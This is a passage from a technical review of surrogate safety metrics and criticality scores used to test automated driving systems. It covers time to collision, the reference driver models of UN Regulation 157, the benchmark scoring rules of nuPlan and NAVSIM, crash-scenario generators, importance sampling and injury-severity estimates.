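| Median | 0.53 m/s | 3.47 s | 3.60 s |

The crossroads example, with an MEI of 1.80 m/s, falls between the 95th and 99th percentiles. This rating assumes that a driver reacts at once, so MEI peaks at 1.80 m/s. If both drivers wait another second, MEI reaches 4.44 m/s, more than twice the 99th-percentile value.

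The table also shows how much the share of encounters flagged as critical depends on the threshold. For ACT, a threshold of 1.5 seconds would flag slightly more than 5% of these encounters, 2 seconds between 10% and 25%, and 3 seconds between 25% and 50%. Cheng and colleagues' 3-second threshold for TTC2D flags 32% of them.

A percentile depends on what is in the sample. Argoverse 2 concentrates on safety-critical and unusual events, and Cheng and colleagues kept only encounters with an MEI above zero, so their percentiles don't represent ordinary driving. If they had added nine harmless encounters for each one they kept, an MEI of 1.52 m/s would be at the 99.5th percentile instead of the 95th, but it would be no more dangerous. The top 1% also consists of only about 15 encounters, so a few more dangerous ones could shift its boundary noticeably.

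If a developer recalculates a percentile threshold, such as the worst 1%, for each version of the software, the same share of encounters will cross it even when a new version halves every score. The threshold has to come from a fixed reference sample, so that each new version can be rated by the share of its encounters that cross it.

The other way to set a threshold is to compare conflicts with actual crashes. AutoChengh did this for GEI, using recorded conflicts and reconstructed crashes between vehicles and powered two-wheelers, and reports that values around 0.68 to 0.94 m/s may mark the transition to high risk. AutoChengh calls this calibration preliminary and says users should recalibrate the range for new datasets, road-user types and settings.

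The warning is justified. When both road users travel straight ahead, GEI and MEI are the same, so the range can be roughly compared with the table. A threshold of 0.68 m/s would flag more than a quarter of the Argoverse encounters, as well as the queuing car, which needs only gentle braking.

### The same cut-in with two drivers

An ego vehicle is travelling at 25 metres per second when another car moves into its lane 15 metres ahead at a steady 20. At that moment TTC is 3 seconds and DRAC is 0.83 m/s². A cautious ego vehicle starts braking after half a second, and a late one after two seconds:

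| | Cautious | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | 3 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Lowest TTC | 2.5 s | 1.0 s |
| Highest DRAC | 1.0 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| Smallest gap | 8.3 m | 2.9 m |

With a 2-second threshold, the cautious drive passes and the late one fails, which is the right result for rating the driver. But if the developer is building a library of difficult scenarios, whether the same cut-in is included depends on which software was driving. A library built with the cautious version would leave out scenarios that the late version handles badly.

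AgentDrive's prompts for easy, medium and hard scenarios specify minimum TTCs of 4, 2.5 and 1.5 seconds, but the lowest TTC in a run depends partly on how the ego vehicle drives. In *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, de Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025) limit criticality scores in automated-vehicle tests to finding and prioritising scenarios, and say the scores don't establish a system's safety by themselves. The paper treats complexity, meaning how much a scenario challenges a driver or system, as separate from criticality.

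### Scoring the start of the scenario

The simplest way to remove the driver's influence on the score is to calculate it before the driver can react. Both ego vehicles above have a TTC of 3 seconds when the other car cuts in, so that value can describe the cut-in itself.

The original version of Regulation 157 worked this way. Under its cut-in clause, reproduced by Lexploria, the system had to avoid a collision if the other car's sideways movement had been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the TTC on entering the lane was long enough. The condition on TTC was

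TTC > (closing speed) / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

This is equivalent to requiring a time to brake of more than 0.35 seconds, with 6 m/s² of braking available. The corresponding limit on time to collision is 0.77 seconds at a closing speed of 5 m/s and 1.6 seconds at 15 m/s. The example cut-in has a time to collision of 3 seconds, far above the limit, so a crash in it would be the system's fault.

The start of a scenario also depends on the driver. If the ego vehicle's driver had noticed the other car drifting and already slowed to 20 metres per second, the TTC at the cut-in would have been infinite. *Towards More Reliable Pre-Crash Virtual Safety Assessment* (Olleja, 2024) distinguishes between keeping a dangerous situation from developing (conflict avoidance) and preventing a crash once it has developed (crash avoidance). Crash databases typically record only the last five seconds or so before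 a crash. A car with adaptive cruise control might have begun slowing earlier, so starting a simulation where the recording begins can put the system in a situation it would never have entered.

In *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems Using Current ADAS*, Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues put Waymo's vehicle through consumer and regulatory track tests designed for driver-assistance systems. In one test, a child-sized dummy steps out from behind two parked cars. The vehicle detected the dummy before the cars hid it, and slowed down before the conflict could begin. It also slowed for the parked cars and for a nearby junction. To produce the conflict, the testers had to add two more vehicles, block the view underneath them, cover the signs on the track and delete the junction from the vehicle's map. In a cut-in test, they reduced the gap from 7.5 to 3 metres to provoke an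 evasive reaction.

The vehicle avoided contact in every run, but whether that shows good conflict avoidance or good crash avoidance depends on the run. The modified tests give no credit for slowing early and the original tests barely involve emergency braking, so results from the two sets are worth reporting separately.

### Whether anybody could have avoided the crash

A test scenario doesn't help to compare drivers if every possible driver would crash in it, or if none would have to do anything. *Criticality Assessment of Simulation-Based AV/ADAS Test Scenarios* (Tulpule, Chen and Vaidya, 2022) calls the first kind over-critical and the second under-critical. It calls a scenario critical if a crash is avoidable, but only with the right action.

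An analyst can easily find under-critical scenarios in a simulator by making the ego vehicle hold its speed and checking whether it crashes. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) did this with 38 cut-ins from an American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. Reviewers had classed all 38 as near-crashes because the driver had to brake suddenly. Without the braking, 24 ended in a crash and 14 in no contact. Hard braking by a human is therefore weak evidence that a scenario would otherwise have ended in a crash.

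To find the over-critical scenarios, the analyst needs a model of the best possible driver. Tulpule and colleagues use optimal control, a mathematical method that finds the best sequence of control inputs within given physical limits. They then estimate the probability of a crash when the control inputs and the vehicle's properties vary slightly. The result doesn't depend on any particular driving software.

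An ego vehicle is travelling at 130 km/h when a lorry at 80 km/h pulls out quickly in front of it. The closing speed is 13.9 metres per second. If the ego vehicle brakes immediately at 7.6 m/s², it needs a gap of 12.7 metres to avoid a collision. Below that, the scenario is over-critical for any driver who can only brake, though a driver with a free lane might still steer around the lorry. Small variations matter near this limit. At 13 metres the collision is avoidable in theory, but a delay of a twentieth of a second uses up 0.7 metres and causes a crash.

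When regulators decide whether to approve a vehicle, they ask whether a good human driver would have avoided the collision. A perfect driver would be too strict a standard, because no human or machine reacts in zero time.

### Reference drivers in UN Regulation 157

Under Regulation 157, an automated system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex provides two computer models of a "competent and careful" driver as guidance on what is preventable in three kinds of motorway scenario: a car cutting in, a car moving out of the lane to reveal a slower one, and the car ahead braking. If the modelled driver avoids a collision in simulation, the automated system should too.

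The first model, which Olleja and colleagues call the competent and careful driver model, works in fixed steps. In a cut-in:

1. The model ignores the other car until it has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
2. It then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. It brakes only if TTC is below 2 seconds.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s².

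This driver needs a gap of 32.7 metres when the lorry leaves its zone, and 16 metres of that gap close during the 1.15-second delay. At gaps between 13 and 33 metres, a collision is avoidable in principle, but this model counts it as unpreventable.

The other model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts whether the two paths will meet and brakes in proportion to the threat, at up to 4 m/s² when a situation might become dangerous and up to 6 m/s² when a collision is imminent. Neither model can steer. According to *Beyond the Proving Ground* (2026), researchers have since extended a reference model to include evasive lane changes.

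*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) interprets "careful" as noticing risks in time and "competent" as driving well in critical situations. A model can have one quality without the other. Olleja and colleagues tested both models on their 38 near-crashes by removing the human driver's braking and letting each model control the car, while the other car followed its recorded path.

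| | Competent and careful driver model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked later than the human | 27 events | 10 events |
| Braked earlier than the human | 7 events | 28 events |
| Did not brake | 4 events | 0 events |
| Median difference in timing | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The three crashes happened when the other car moved sideways quickly, and the model has no term for sideways speed. If a car 1.8 metres wide drifts at 0.5 metres per second in a 3.5-metre lane, it is only 0.1 metres over the line after the model's 1.15 seconds. At 1.5 metres per second, it is 1.25 metres over. A human driver would treat these as different situations.

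The Fuzzy Safety Model made the opposite mistake. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the human driver, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away. An earlier study of everyday motorway traffic found that the model often reacted to cars that never left their lane.

Leaving out crashes meant that every human driver in the sample had avoided a collision, which would make any model look worse by comparison. This can't explain much of the difference, though, because only three of the 685 events from which the researchers drew their sample were crashes. A more serious limitation is that they also excluded distracted drivers and drivers who steered, which left 38 events of one type. That is enough to show that the first model can do worse than attentive humans in fast cut-ins, but not to estimate how often.

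These errors carry over into the ratings. If a system crashed in the same three cut-ins as the first model, the model would classify the crashes as unpreventable, although three ordinary drivers had prevented them. An oversensitive model has the reverse effect. It may brake at an early, meaningless drift and avoid a collision that no careful human could, so the system fails a test that a good driver would also fail. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) adds that the effect of the numbers chosen to describe a scenario depends on the driver model and the pass criteria, so correcting the model alone isn't enough to correct the rating.

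An automated system may also be able to avoid a crash that it would be excused for. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), Regulation 157 recognises that an automated system can prevent some collisions that a competent human can't. In the lorry example, a system that reacts in 0.2 seconds instead of 1.15 needs a gap of only 19.5 metres. A developer who stops analysing a scenario once the reference driver has crashed won't find out whether the system has this advantage.

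The competent-driver standard is about to extend well beyond motorways. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a UN forum approved rules requiring fully automated driving systems to match or exceed a competent human driver. The regulation is not yet in force, and a notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the competent driver as a general comparator and does not presume that any one method is better. Manufacturers could use a reference driver, a description of good behaviour or both, as long as they explain their choice. This avoids tying approval to a flawed model, but two manufacturers could label the same crash differently.

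### Waymo's collision avoidance testing

Waymo's collision avoidance testing simulates conflicts that other road users start and that require an urgent reaction. It uses Waymo's own reference driver, NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". NIEON is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone, which makes it better than the average driver. Its response time varies with the situation, and is shorter when events depart quickly and clearly from what a driver would expect. It therefore accounts for urgency, which Olleja and colleagues found missing from both UN models.

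Waymo compares its software with NIEON on collisions and on the estimated risk of serious injury, over groups of scenarios rather than one at a time. Grouping prevents a single scenario in which neither can avoid a collision from deciding the result, and the injury estimate accounts for less severe impacts. In simulations of reconstructed fatal crashes that Waymo published in 2022, NIEON avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. The software's 25% collision rate alone would not have shown that an attentive human would have done worse.

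The comparison is only as good as the benchmark model, which the company that built the software also built. The comparison also leaves out conflicts that the software causes, which need other tests.

### TTC in the nuPlan and NAVSIM benchmarks

Researchers who develop planning software, the part of a driving system that chooses the vehicle's path, often compare results on two public benchmarks, nuPlan and NAVSIM. Both give each scenario a score between 0 and 1 that includes TTC as a pass-or-fail item.

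In nuPlan's closed-loop tests, where the software drives a simulated car through a recorded scene, the score is a weighted average multiplied by several penalties. The average gives a weight of 5 to progress along the route, 5 to TTC, 4 to keeping to the speed limit and 2 to comfort. The penalties can reduce the whole score to zero, for example when the car is at fault in a collision with another road user. The TTC item is 1 if TTC stays above 0.95 seconds throughout and 0 otherwise.

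NAVSIM scores a planned path of four seconds, during which the other road users follow their recorded trajectories:

score = (no at-fault collision) × (stays on the road) × (5 × progress + 5 × TTC + 2 × comfort) / 12

Its TTC item also checks about a second ahead.

The threshold is therefore much lower than most of those in the first table, and the run with a lowest TTC of 1.2 seconds would pass. A run with a lowest TTC of 0.96 seconds would also pass, with the same credit as one whose TTC never fell below 10 seconds. A planner loses 5/16 of its nuPlan score whether its TTC falls to 0.94 seconds for a single frame or it tailgates at that level for the entire run. Tuning software to these scores strongly rewards staying just above the threshold, with no added reward for a larger margin.

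The weights also determine how much slowing down changes a plan's score. In NAVSIM, a plan that is perfect except for a TTC below the threshold scores 7/12, or 0.58. A plan that gives up half its progress to keep its TTC above the threshold scores 0.79, so slowing down that much improves the score. Slowing further once TTC is above the threshold lowers it.

A low TTC threshold is more of a problem when the horizon is short. Suppose a NAVSIM plan ends with the car travelling at 20 metres per second, 22 metres behind a stationary vehicle. TTC is 1.1 seconds and no collision has happened yet, so the plan passes both checks. To stop in time, the car would need to brake at 9.1 m/s², more than the roughly 8 m/s² available on dry asphalt. A check on required braking would catch this plan using information the benchmark already has.

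Neither score originally accounted for the scenario's difficulty. If another car cuts in so closely that TTC is 0.8 seconds before the planner can react, the planner loses the TTC points as if it had caused the danger. The second version of NAVSIM partly corrects this by waiving a penalty when the human driver in the recording incurred the same one. This makes the human a simple but rather lenient reference driver, because the planner isn't penalized for tailgating if the human was tailgating too.

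## Using scores to find and generate dangerous scenarios

The scores so far have rated drives that already existed. Developers also use them to decide what to simulate, because a simulator that reproduces ordinary traffic spends nearly all its time on driving in which nothing happens. They do this in three ways:

- They rank recorded traffic and test the clips with the worst scores. The score is a filter.
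- They vary the settings of a scenario, such as the gap at a cut-in, and look for the values with the worst score. The score is the objective of the search, or the reward if the program uses reinforcement learning.
- They push a generative model, which has learnt to produce realistic traffic, towards dangerous trajectories. The score guides the model as it generates.

The scoring rules described below use measures such as TTC, distance and impact speed, not EI or MEI. The closest use of MEI is Cheng and colleagues' ranking of 1,548 urban encounters, which a developer could use as a filter by testing only the top few per cent.

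### Ranking recorded traffic

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* that TTC, headway and PET cover only two vehicles at a time and depend on fixed thresholds, so a filter based on them can miss dangerous clips. A risk field, which assigns a level of danger to every point around a vehicle, captures more but takes too long to calculate for every frame of a large archive.

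Their solution is to calculate the field only during training. A neural network receives the start of each clip and learns to predict the risk in the rest of it. The target risk values combine a risk field with a cost based on kinetic energy and the vehicles' outlines. The trained network then scores each new clip in a single pass, and the developer tests the clips with the highest scores.

On the FLUID traffic dataset, the network had an AUC of 0.792, meaning it ranks a random hazardous clip above a random harmless one 79% of the time. This ranking is less useful when hazardous clips are rare. Suppose an archive of 100,000 clips contains 100 hazardous ones, and the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread. A team that reviews the 1,000 highest-scoring clips would find about 12 of the 100 hazardous ones, compared with about 1 if it picked 1,000 clips at random.

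A filter that keeps only the worst clips also produces a test set that does not resemble ordinary driving. In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) select cases from a very large study of everyday driving so that the selection resembles real driving as a whole and also covers the high-risk corner cases.

### Searching for the worst case

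A search program simulates a scenario, scores it, changes the settings and repeats. This works well only if the score improves as the scenario gets closer to a collision. In the crossroads near miss, car B is 30 metres from the crossing point. Moving it to 28 metres brings the cars closer to colliding, but TTC2D stays infinite and MEI stays zero, so neither score can guide the search at this stage. InDepth rises from −2.62 to −1.20 metres, and reaches zero with B at 26.3 metres. A search could therefore use InDepth until the cars are on a collision course, then switch to MEI or EA.

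DeepScenario is an open collection of 33,530 simulated scenarios produced by searches of this kind. The ego vehicle ran Apollo, an open driving system, on four roads in San Francisco. *Synthetic vs. Real*, by Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, reports that the search varied the roads, the weather and the behaviour of other road users, choosing changes at random, greedily or by reinforcement learning. The reward was TTC, distance to obstacles or jerk. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, measures discomfort more than danger. Of the scenarios, 1,050 (3.1%) ended in a collision.

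*Full Coverage Testing Method for Automated Driving System in Logical Scenario Parameters* (2025) distinguishes online searches like this one, whose results depend on the system under test, from offline methods, which build a fixed scenario library without using that system. Independent testers need a fixed library to compare different systems.

The search can aim for a chosen level of danger instead of the worst score, as Li, Temmen and colleagues (2026) do in *Scenario Generation in Roundabouts with Adjustable Interaction Intensity*. Their score is the difference between the times at which an entering car and a circulating car would reach the point where their lanes meet. Suppose the entering car is 20 metres from that point, travelling at 8 metres per second, and the circulating car is 30 metres from it, travelling at 7 metres per second. After subtracting 2 metres from each distance for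 the size of the car, the arrival times are 2.25 and 4 seconds, so the score is 1.75 seconds.

The program generates the two cars separately, and the entering car doesn't yield. It then tries shifting the circulating car's timing by up to 12 seconds either way, in steps of 0.12 seconds and in random order, until the lowest score during the approach falls within the target range. In the example, shifting the circulating car 1.2 seconds earlier reduces the score to 0.55 seconds.

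Next, the program generates the entering car again, this time with yielding, and adjusts the yielding strength between 0 and 1. More yielding gives a larger safety margin, so the developer gets a series of scenarios on the same route, from near-critical to comfortable. The developer can use these to find the point at which emergency braking should intervene.

### Steering a generative model

A generative traffic model turns random numbers into plausible accelerations and turn rates for each vehicle. Because it learns from ordinary recordings, it rarely produces a crash by itself. *RiskFlow* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses two scores, TTC and distance, to make crashes more likely. It uses TTC to select the vehicles with the highest short-term risk, then adjusts their motion to reduce the distance to the nearest vehicle outside the selected group, with a penalty for leaving the road.

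Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CCFM*, specify the crash itself. During the simulation, CCFM repeats these steps every half second:

1. It scores every other vehicle for four types of collision: rear-end, side, cut-in and head-on. The score is the average of three ratings, for how near the vehicle is, how well its angle suits that type of collision, and how well the road layout does. The best combination determines the attacker and the type of crash.
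2. It sets a time for the collision, using the time until the two centres are closest, as EI does. The result has to be between 0.5 and 1 second.
3. It sets three conditions for that moment. The right parts of the vehicles must touch, their headings must suit the type of crash, and the closing speed must reach a minimum, which is 2 metres per second for a rear-end collision and 7 for a head-on one.
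4. The generative model builds the attacker's motion in 20 steps. After each step, CCFM changes the motion slightly to bring it closer to meeting the conditions.

The ego vehicle can still brake or swerve, so many attempts fail. CCFM and three earlier generators ran for 8 seconds on scenes from the nuScenes driving dataset, against the same planner:

| Generator | Runs with a collision | Mean impact speed | Criticality Score |
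|---|---|---|---|
| CCDiff | 4.0% | 0.3 m/s | 0.10 |
| SAFE-SIM | 25.8% | 0.8 m/s | 0.42 |
| STRIVE | 20.8% | 1.9 m/s | 0.56 |
| CCFM | 46.4% | 2.8 m/s | 1.00 |

The last column combines the other two:

Criticality Score = ½ × (collision rate / highest collision rate + impact speed / highest impact speed)

The published definition also multiplies the collision rate by the share of crashes of the intended type, but the scores in this comparison match the version without that factor. STRIVE causes fewer collisions than SAFE-SIM but scores higher because its impacts are faster.

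The score depends on which generators are in the table. Without CCFM, STRIVE would score 0.90 and SAFE-SIM 0.71, even though their crashes would be the same. It is therefore better to compare the collision rates and impact speeds directly.

In a separate test, the collision rate depended heavily on the steering method. CCFM's underlying model caused collisions in 8.2% of runs without steering. Adding a penalty that favours collisions raised this to 10.2%, and correcting the motion after each step raised it to 46.4%. Penalties can work better than this, since SAFE-SIM, which also uses one, reached 25.8% with its own model.

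### The conditions behind SG-CADVLM's 88.1%

SG-CADVLM builds scenarios from American crash reports. A language model that can also read images takes each report's text and road diagram and writes the road layout and the vehicles' movements as simulator files. To keep the output close to the report, the program compares the model's word probabilities with and without the report, and favours the words that the report makes more likely.

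In this system, the score plays no part in generation and only rates the finished scenarios. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SG-CADVLM*, award points for four conditions:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Share of instances with a collision above 0.3 | 5 |
| Lowest TTC below 1.0 s | 5 |
| Lowest PET below 1.5 s | 4 |
| Smallest distance below 2.0 m | 3 |

A scenario with 10 points or more is critical, and one with 6 to 9 is high-risk. Any two of the four conditions add up to at least 7 points, and no single condition gives more than 5, so a scenario is critical or high-risk exactly when it meets at least two conditions. SG-CADVLM produced critical or high-risk scenarios for 96 of 109 crash reports (88.1%), compared with 34 (31.2%) for its baseline, Omnitester.

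The TTC condition is weak because the formula divides the distance between the vehicles by their relative speed and ignores the direction of their relative motion. Two cars that pass safely in opposite lanes, 3 metres apart and each travelling at 15 metres per second, have a TTC of 0.1 seconds. The average TTC was 0.31 seconds for the baseline and 0.24 for SG-CADVLM. If these averages cover all the scenarios, at least 69% of the baseline's scenarios also met the TTC condition. PET differed much more, averaging 6.12 seconds for the baseline and 1.34 for SG-CADVLM.

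It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the new way of using the crash reports. Zhao and colleagues attribute the improvement to the file that controls the vehicles. SG-CADVLM scripts the vehicles' behaviour in a format called OpenSCENARIO, while the baseline gives them routes in SUMO, where vehicles normally follow driving models that avoid collisions. A fairer test would use the same format for both.

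Every report describes a crash, so a perfect reconstruction would always contain one. The 13 scenarios with lower ratings are probably failed reconstructions rather than milder tests.

### How optimising a score goes wrong

A program that is scored only on reducing the distance to the ego vehicle is not rewarded for making the attacker brake. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, compared the last four seconds before impact in real and generated crashes. In real crashes, drivers slowed down more and more as the collision approached. In crashes generated by STRIVE and another generator, LD-scene, the attackers mostly accelerated into the conflict and hardly reacted before impact. A planner trained to avoid such attackers may be learning to handle behavior that is rare on real roads.

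Penalties for leaving the road or accelerating abnormally remove only the most obviously unrealistic driving. The CCFM paper measures how far attackers stray from the paths that the same vehicles took in the recordings. The average deviation was 12.0 metres for CCFM, 8.1 for SAFE-SIM and 15.9 for STRIVE. Some deviation is necessary, since the recorded vehicles didn't crash, but its size doesn't show whether a person would drive like that.

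An attacker can also raise the collision rate by creating situations in which the ego vehicle cannot avoid a crash. CCFM's evaluation does not separate avoidable from unavoidable collisions. At least some were avoidable, because the collision rate was 51.6% with the intelligent driver model but 36.1% with a planner that has explicit collision avoidance.

The third problem is that a search can keep finding nearly the same crash. Once it has found one manoeuvre that causes a crash, it can get the same reward again by changing the speed slightly, so a thousand crashes may reveal only one fault. Of CCFM's collisions, 50.5% hit the rear of the ego vehicle, where the planner often has the least influence over the outcome. CCFM offers a remedy because it lets a developer request a certain number of each type of crash instead of accepting whichever type is easiest to produce.

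### Generated crashes compared with real ones

Song and colleagues compared 1,049 simulated collisions from DeepScenario with 282 real ones that companies had reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. They had excluded reports that were hard to read and crashes in which a human was driving.

| | Real collisions | DeepScenario |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 63.5% | 41.4% |
| Sideswipe | 17.4% | 34.6% |
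| Broadside | 8.5% | 10.4% |
| Head-on | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Vehicle and pedestrian | 0.4% | 10.1% |
| In rain | 5.0% | 49.2% |
| In the dark | 33.0% | 49.6% |

Nearly half of the simulated collisions happened in rain because the search used rain and sunshine about equally often. The two distributions of collision types also differ substantially. For them to match, 29% of the simulated collisions would have to change type, a share called the total variation distance.

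Song and colleagues also measured how similar individual scenarios were, and DeepScenario did well here, with 17 of its 24 distinct scenarios exactly matching a real collision. But the comparison used only weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and type of collision. DeepScenario has two kinds of weather, two kinds of lighting and six types of collision, which makes 24 combinations, and the other two attributes add no more. A match therefore shows that both datasets contain, for example, a rear-end collision on a clear day, but not whether the vehicles moved in similar ways.

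The real collisions are also an imperfect standard, because they involve several companies' vehicles and the reports don't record how much each company tested at night or near pedestrians. Pedestrian collisions may be rare in the reports partly because companies avoided difficult places.

CrashSim, Peng and colleagues' generator, uses a small library of real crashes and near-crashes reconstructed from an American study of everyday driving. For each nuScenes scene, a language model that reads images picks a vehicle that could plausibly cause a crash. The program then searches the library for a similar event, matching first by type of conflict, then by event and finally by motion. It copies six seconds of the recorded vehicle's changes in distance and direction and applies them to the chosen vehicle, starting from its current position.

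CrashSim uses this result to steer a generative model, along with the times at which the real driver became aware of the risk and began to react. Surrogate measures help to set these times. For instance, awareness begins when TTC falls below a threshold, and the emergency response begins when the driver also brakes hard enough. CrashSim also includes a term that encourages a collision.

The emergency response took up 32% of the sequence in the real crashes and 22% in CrashSim's. When Peng and colleagues removed the library of real records, it fell to 12%. The records therefore helped, but the simulated drivers still spent a smaller share of the sequence reacting than real drivers did.

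The mix of crash types was closer to that of real crashes, with a total variation distance of 0.093 across five broad categories. Without the language model, the distance was 0.281. CrashSim guides the language model with statistics on real crash types, which explains part of this agreement. Lane-change crashes were still too common because nuScenes has many vehicles in neighbouring lanes.

Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to create nuCrash, a set of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes, and tested five planners on it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the best and worst planners' scores grew from 0.08 on ordinary nuScenes scenes to 0.58 on nuCrash. The ordinary scenes barely distinguished the planners, which is a good reason to use generated crashes. But CrashSim generated each attack against the recorded ego vehicle and then replayed it for every planner, so a planner may avoid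 the attack just by driving a little slower.

### Weighting scenarios by how often they occur

Only 5.0% of the real collisions in California happened in rain, although it rained on 18.6% of days in San Francisco in 2023. The companies may have driven very little in rain, so these figures don't show that rain makes automated vehicles safer. This problem is worse with generated scenarios, because the developer decides how often each situation appears.

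Importance sampling solves it by simulating rare, dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correcting for this in the result. The RiskFlow paper credits Zhao and co-workers with using it to speed up tests of lane-change cut-ins. Each run gets a weight:

weight = (share of real traffic) / (share of generated scenarios)

Suppose a developer generates 1,000 cut-ins and divides them by the size of the gap:

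| Gap | Share of real cut-ins | Share generated | Runs | Crashes | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 99% | 20% | 200 | 0 | 4.95 |
| Tight | 0.9% | 40% | 400 | 4 | 0.0225 |
| Very tight | 0.1% | 40% | 400 | 80 | 0.0025 |

The software crashed in 84 of the 1,000 runs, or 8.4%. To estimate the crash rate in real traffic, the developer adds up the weights of the runs that crashed and divides by the number of runs:

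(4 × 0.0225 + 80 × 0.0025) / 1,000 = 0.00029

This is 2.9 crashes per 10,000 cut-ins, almost 300 times lower than the raw share. To get a crash rate per mile, the developer also needs to know how many cut-ins happen per mile.

Now suppose a different generator makes 80% of its cut-ins very tight, 10% tight and 10% wide. The same software would crash in about 161 of 1,000 runs. The raw share of crashes nearly doubles, but the weights change too, so the estimate is still 2.9 per 10,000. A larger share of critical scenarios therefore reflects how the generator chooses scenarios and doesn't measure how often the software would crash on the road.

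Importance sampling is faster because it needs fewer runs. If the developer had drawn 1,000 cut-ins at random from real traffic, the expected number of crashes would have been 0.29, so there would most likely have been none. Random sampling would need roughly 120,000 runs to match the weighted estimate's standard error of about 17%.

The estimate is only as accurate as the shares of real traffic it uses. If very tight gaps make up 0.2% of real cut-ins instead of 0.1%, the rate becomes 4.9 per 10,000 from the same simulations. These shares are hard to measure because the situations that matter most are the rarest in the recordings.

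Situations that look safe can also lead to crashes. If the software sometimes fails to detect a car that cuts in with a wide gap, and crashes once in 10,000 such cut-ins, the true crash rate is about a third higher than the estimate. With 200 wide-gap runs, the developer would almost certainly see no such crash. If one occurred, its weight of 4.95 would raise the estimate from 2.9 to 52 per 10,000. A generator guided by a criticality score tends to produce few of these cases, because a wide gap scores as safe until the software makes its mistake.

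The weights are much harder to calculate for a steered generative model than in this example. CCFM chooses the attacker, corrects its motion after each step and then keeps the best of 20 candidate trajectories. The developer would have to work out how much more likely each trajectory is under this process than in real traffic, which the CCFM paper does not report.

CrashSim's realistic mix of crash types doesn't provide the weights either. The mix reflects how common each type is among real crashes, but the weights depend on how often each situation arises in all driving, including the many times it ends safely.

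## Risks that the scores leave out

A cut-in with a wide gap scores as safe even if the software fails to detect it, because criticality scores depend only on how two road users are moving. Westhofen and colleagues note that most metrics cover only some of the spatial, temporal, dynamic, perceptual and environmental factors behind criticality, and recommend combining several. But adding more motion scores doesn't help if they all lack the same information. EI, MEI, GEI and EA all leave out injuries, road edges and what a driver has noticed.

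### How badly someone would be hurt

A car travelling at 30 km/h has a pedestrian standing in its lane 6.9 metres ahead. Another car, travelling at 60 km/h, has one 27.8 metres ahead. Both need to brake at 5 m/s² to stop in time, and they would need the same braking for an oncoming car that had stopped in the lane. In this table the pedestrian is half a metre wide and the cars are 1.8 metres wide:

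| Encounter | DRAC | TTC | MEI | Risk of serious injury or death if hit at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, 30 km/h | 5 m/s² | 0.83 s | 1.38 m/s | 16% |
| Pedestrian, 60 km/h | 5 m/s² | 1.67 s | 0.69 m/s | 75% |
| Stopped car, 30 km/h | 5 m/s² | 0.83 s | 2.16 m/s | Below 10% |
| Stopped car, 60 km/h | 5 m/s² | 1.67 s | 1.08 m/s | Below 10% |

The pedestrian risks come from formulas in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024), which were fitted to 202 crashes. They apply to a person and vehicle with the sample's average characteristics. "Serious" means at least 3 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 0 to 6. The risk of death rises even more steeply, from 0.8% to 24%.

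The limit for car drivers comes from *Safe speeds* (Lübbe, Wu and Jeppsson, 2022), a study of German crashes against the front of a car. A 10% risk of serious injury corresponded to a closing speed of 29 km/h for pedestrians, 44 for cyclists, 48 for motorcyclists and 112 for car drivers.

MEI is lowest when the car approaches a pedestrian at 60 km/h, although that collision would cause by far the worst injuries. This is because more time is left than at 30 km/h, and the car needs to move less far sideways to pass a pedestrian than to pass another car. DRAC is the same in all four encounters.

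The table assumes that nobody brakes. If each driver reacts after one second and then brakes at 8 m/s², the slower car hits the pedestrian at 30 km/h, before its driver starts to brake. The faster car has more time and slows to 36 km/h before impact. The risks of serious injury are then 16% for the slower car and 25% for the faster one, so an estimate of severity depends heavily on the assumed reaction.

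The risk of injury also depends on the height of the vehicle's front end. Monfort and Mueller estimate that the risk of serious injury at 56 km/h is 51.8% if the front edge of the bonnet is as high as on the median passenger car in their sample, and 90.5% if it is as high as on the median pickup. At 24 km/h the figures are 9.4% and 10.8%. The indices use a vehicle's length and width but not its height, so swapping a car for a pickup with the same footprint would not change any score.

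Time measures may miss the most severe encounters, because the closest encounters are not necessarily the fastest. *Applying Extreme Value Models to Surrogate Measures for Traffic Safety Analysis* (Borsos, 2019) paired two time measures with two speed-related ones, relative speed and Extended Delta-V, for left-turning and oncoming vehicles at a signalised junction in Minsk. At extreme values, the time measures had little or no relationship with the speed-related ones. The study covers only one junction and one kind of conflict, but it supports reporting severity separately.

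Delta-V is the change in a road user's velocity during a crash, and the extended version accounts for the vehicles' masses and the angle of collision. If a 1.5-tonne car and a 15-tonne lorry collide at a closing speed of 10 metres per second and stay together, the car's velocity changes by 9.1 metres per second and the lorry's by 0.9. The car's occupants are in much more danger, but the TTC is the same for both vehicles.

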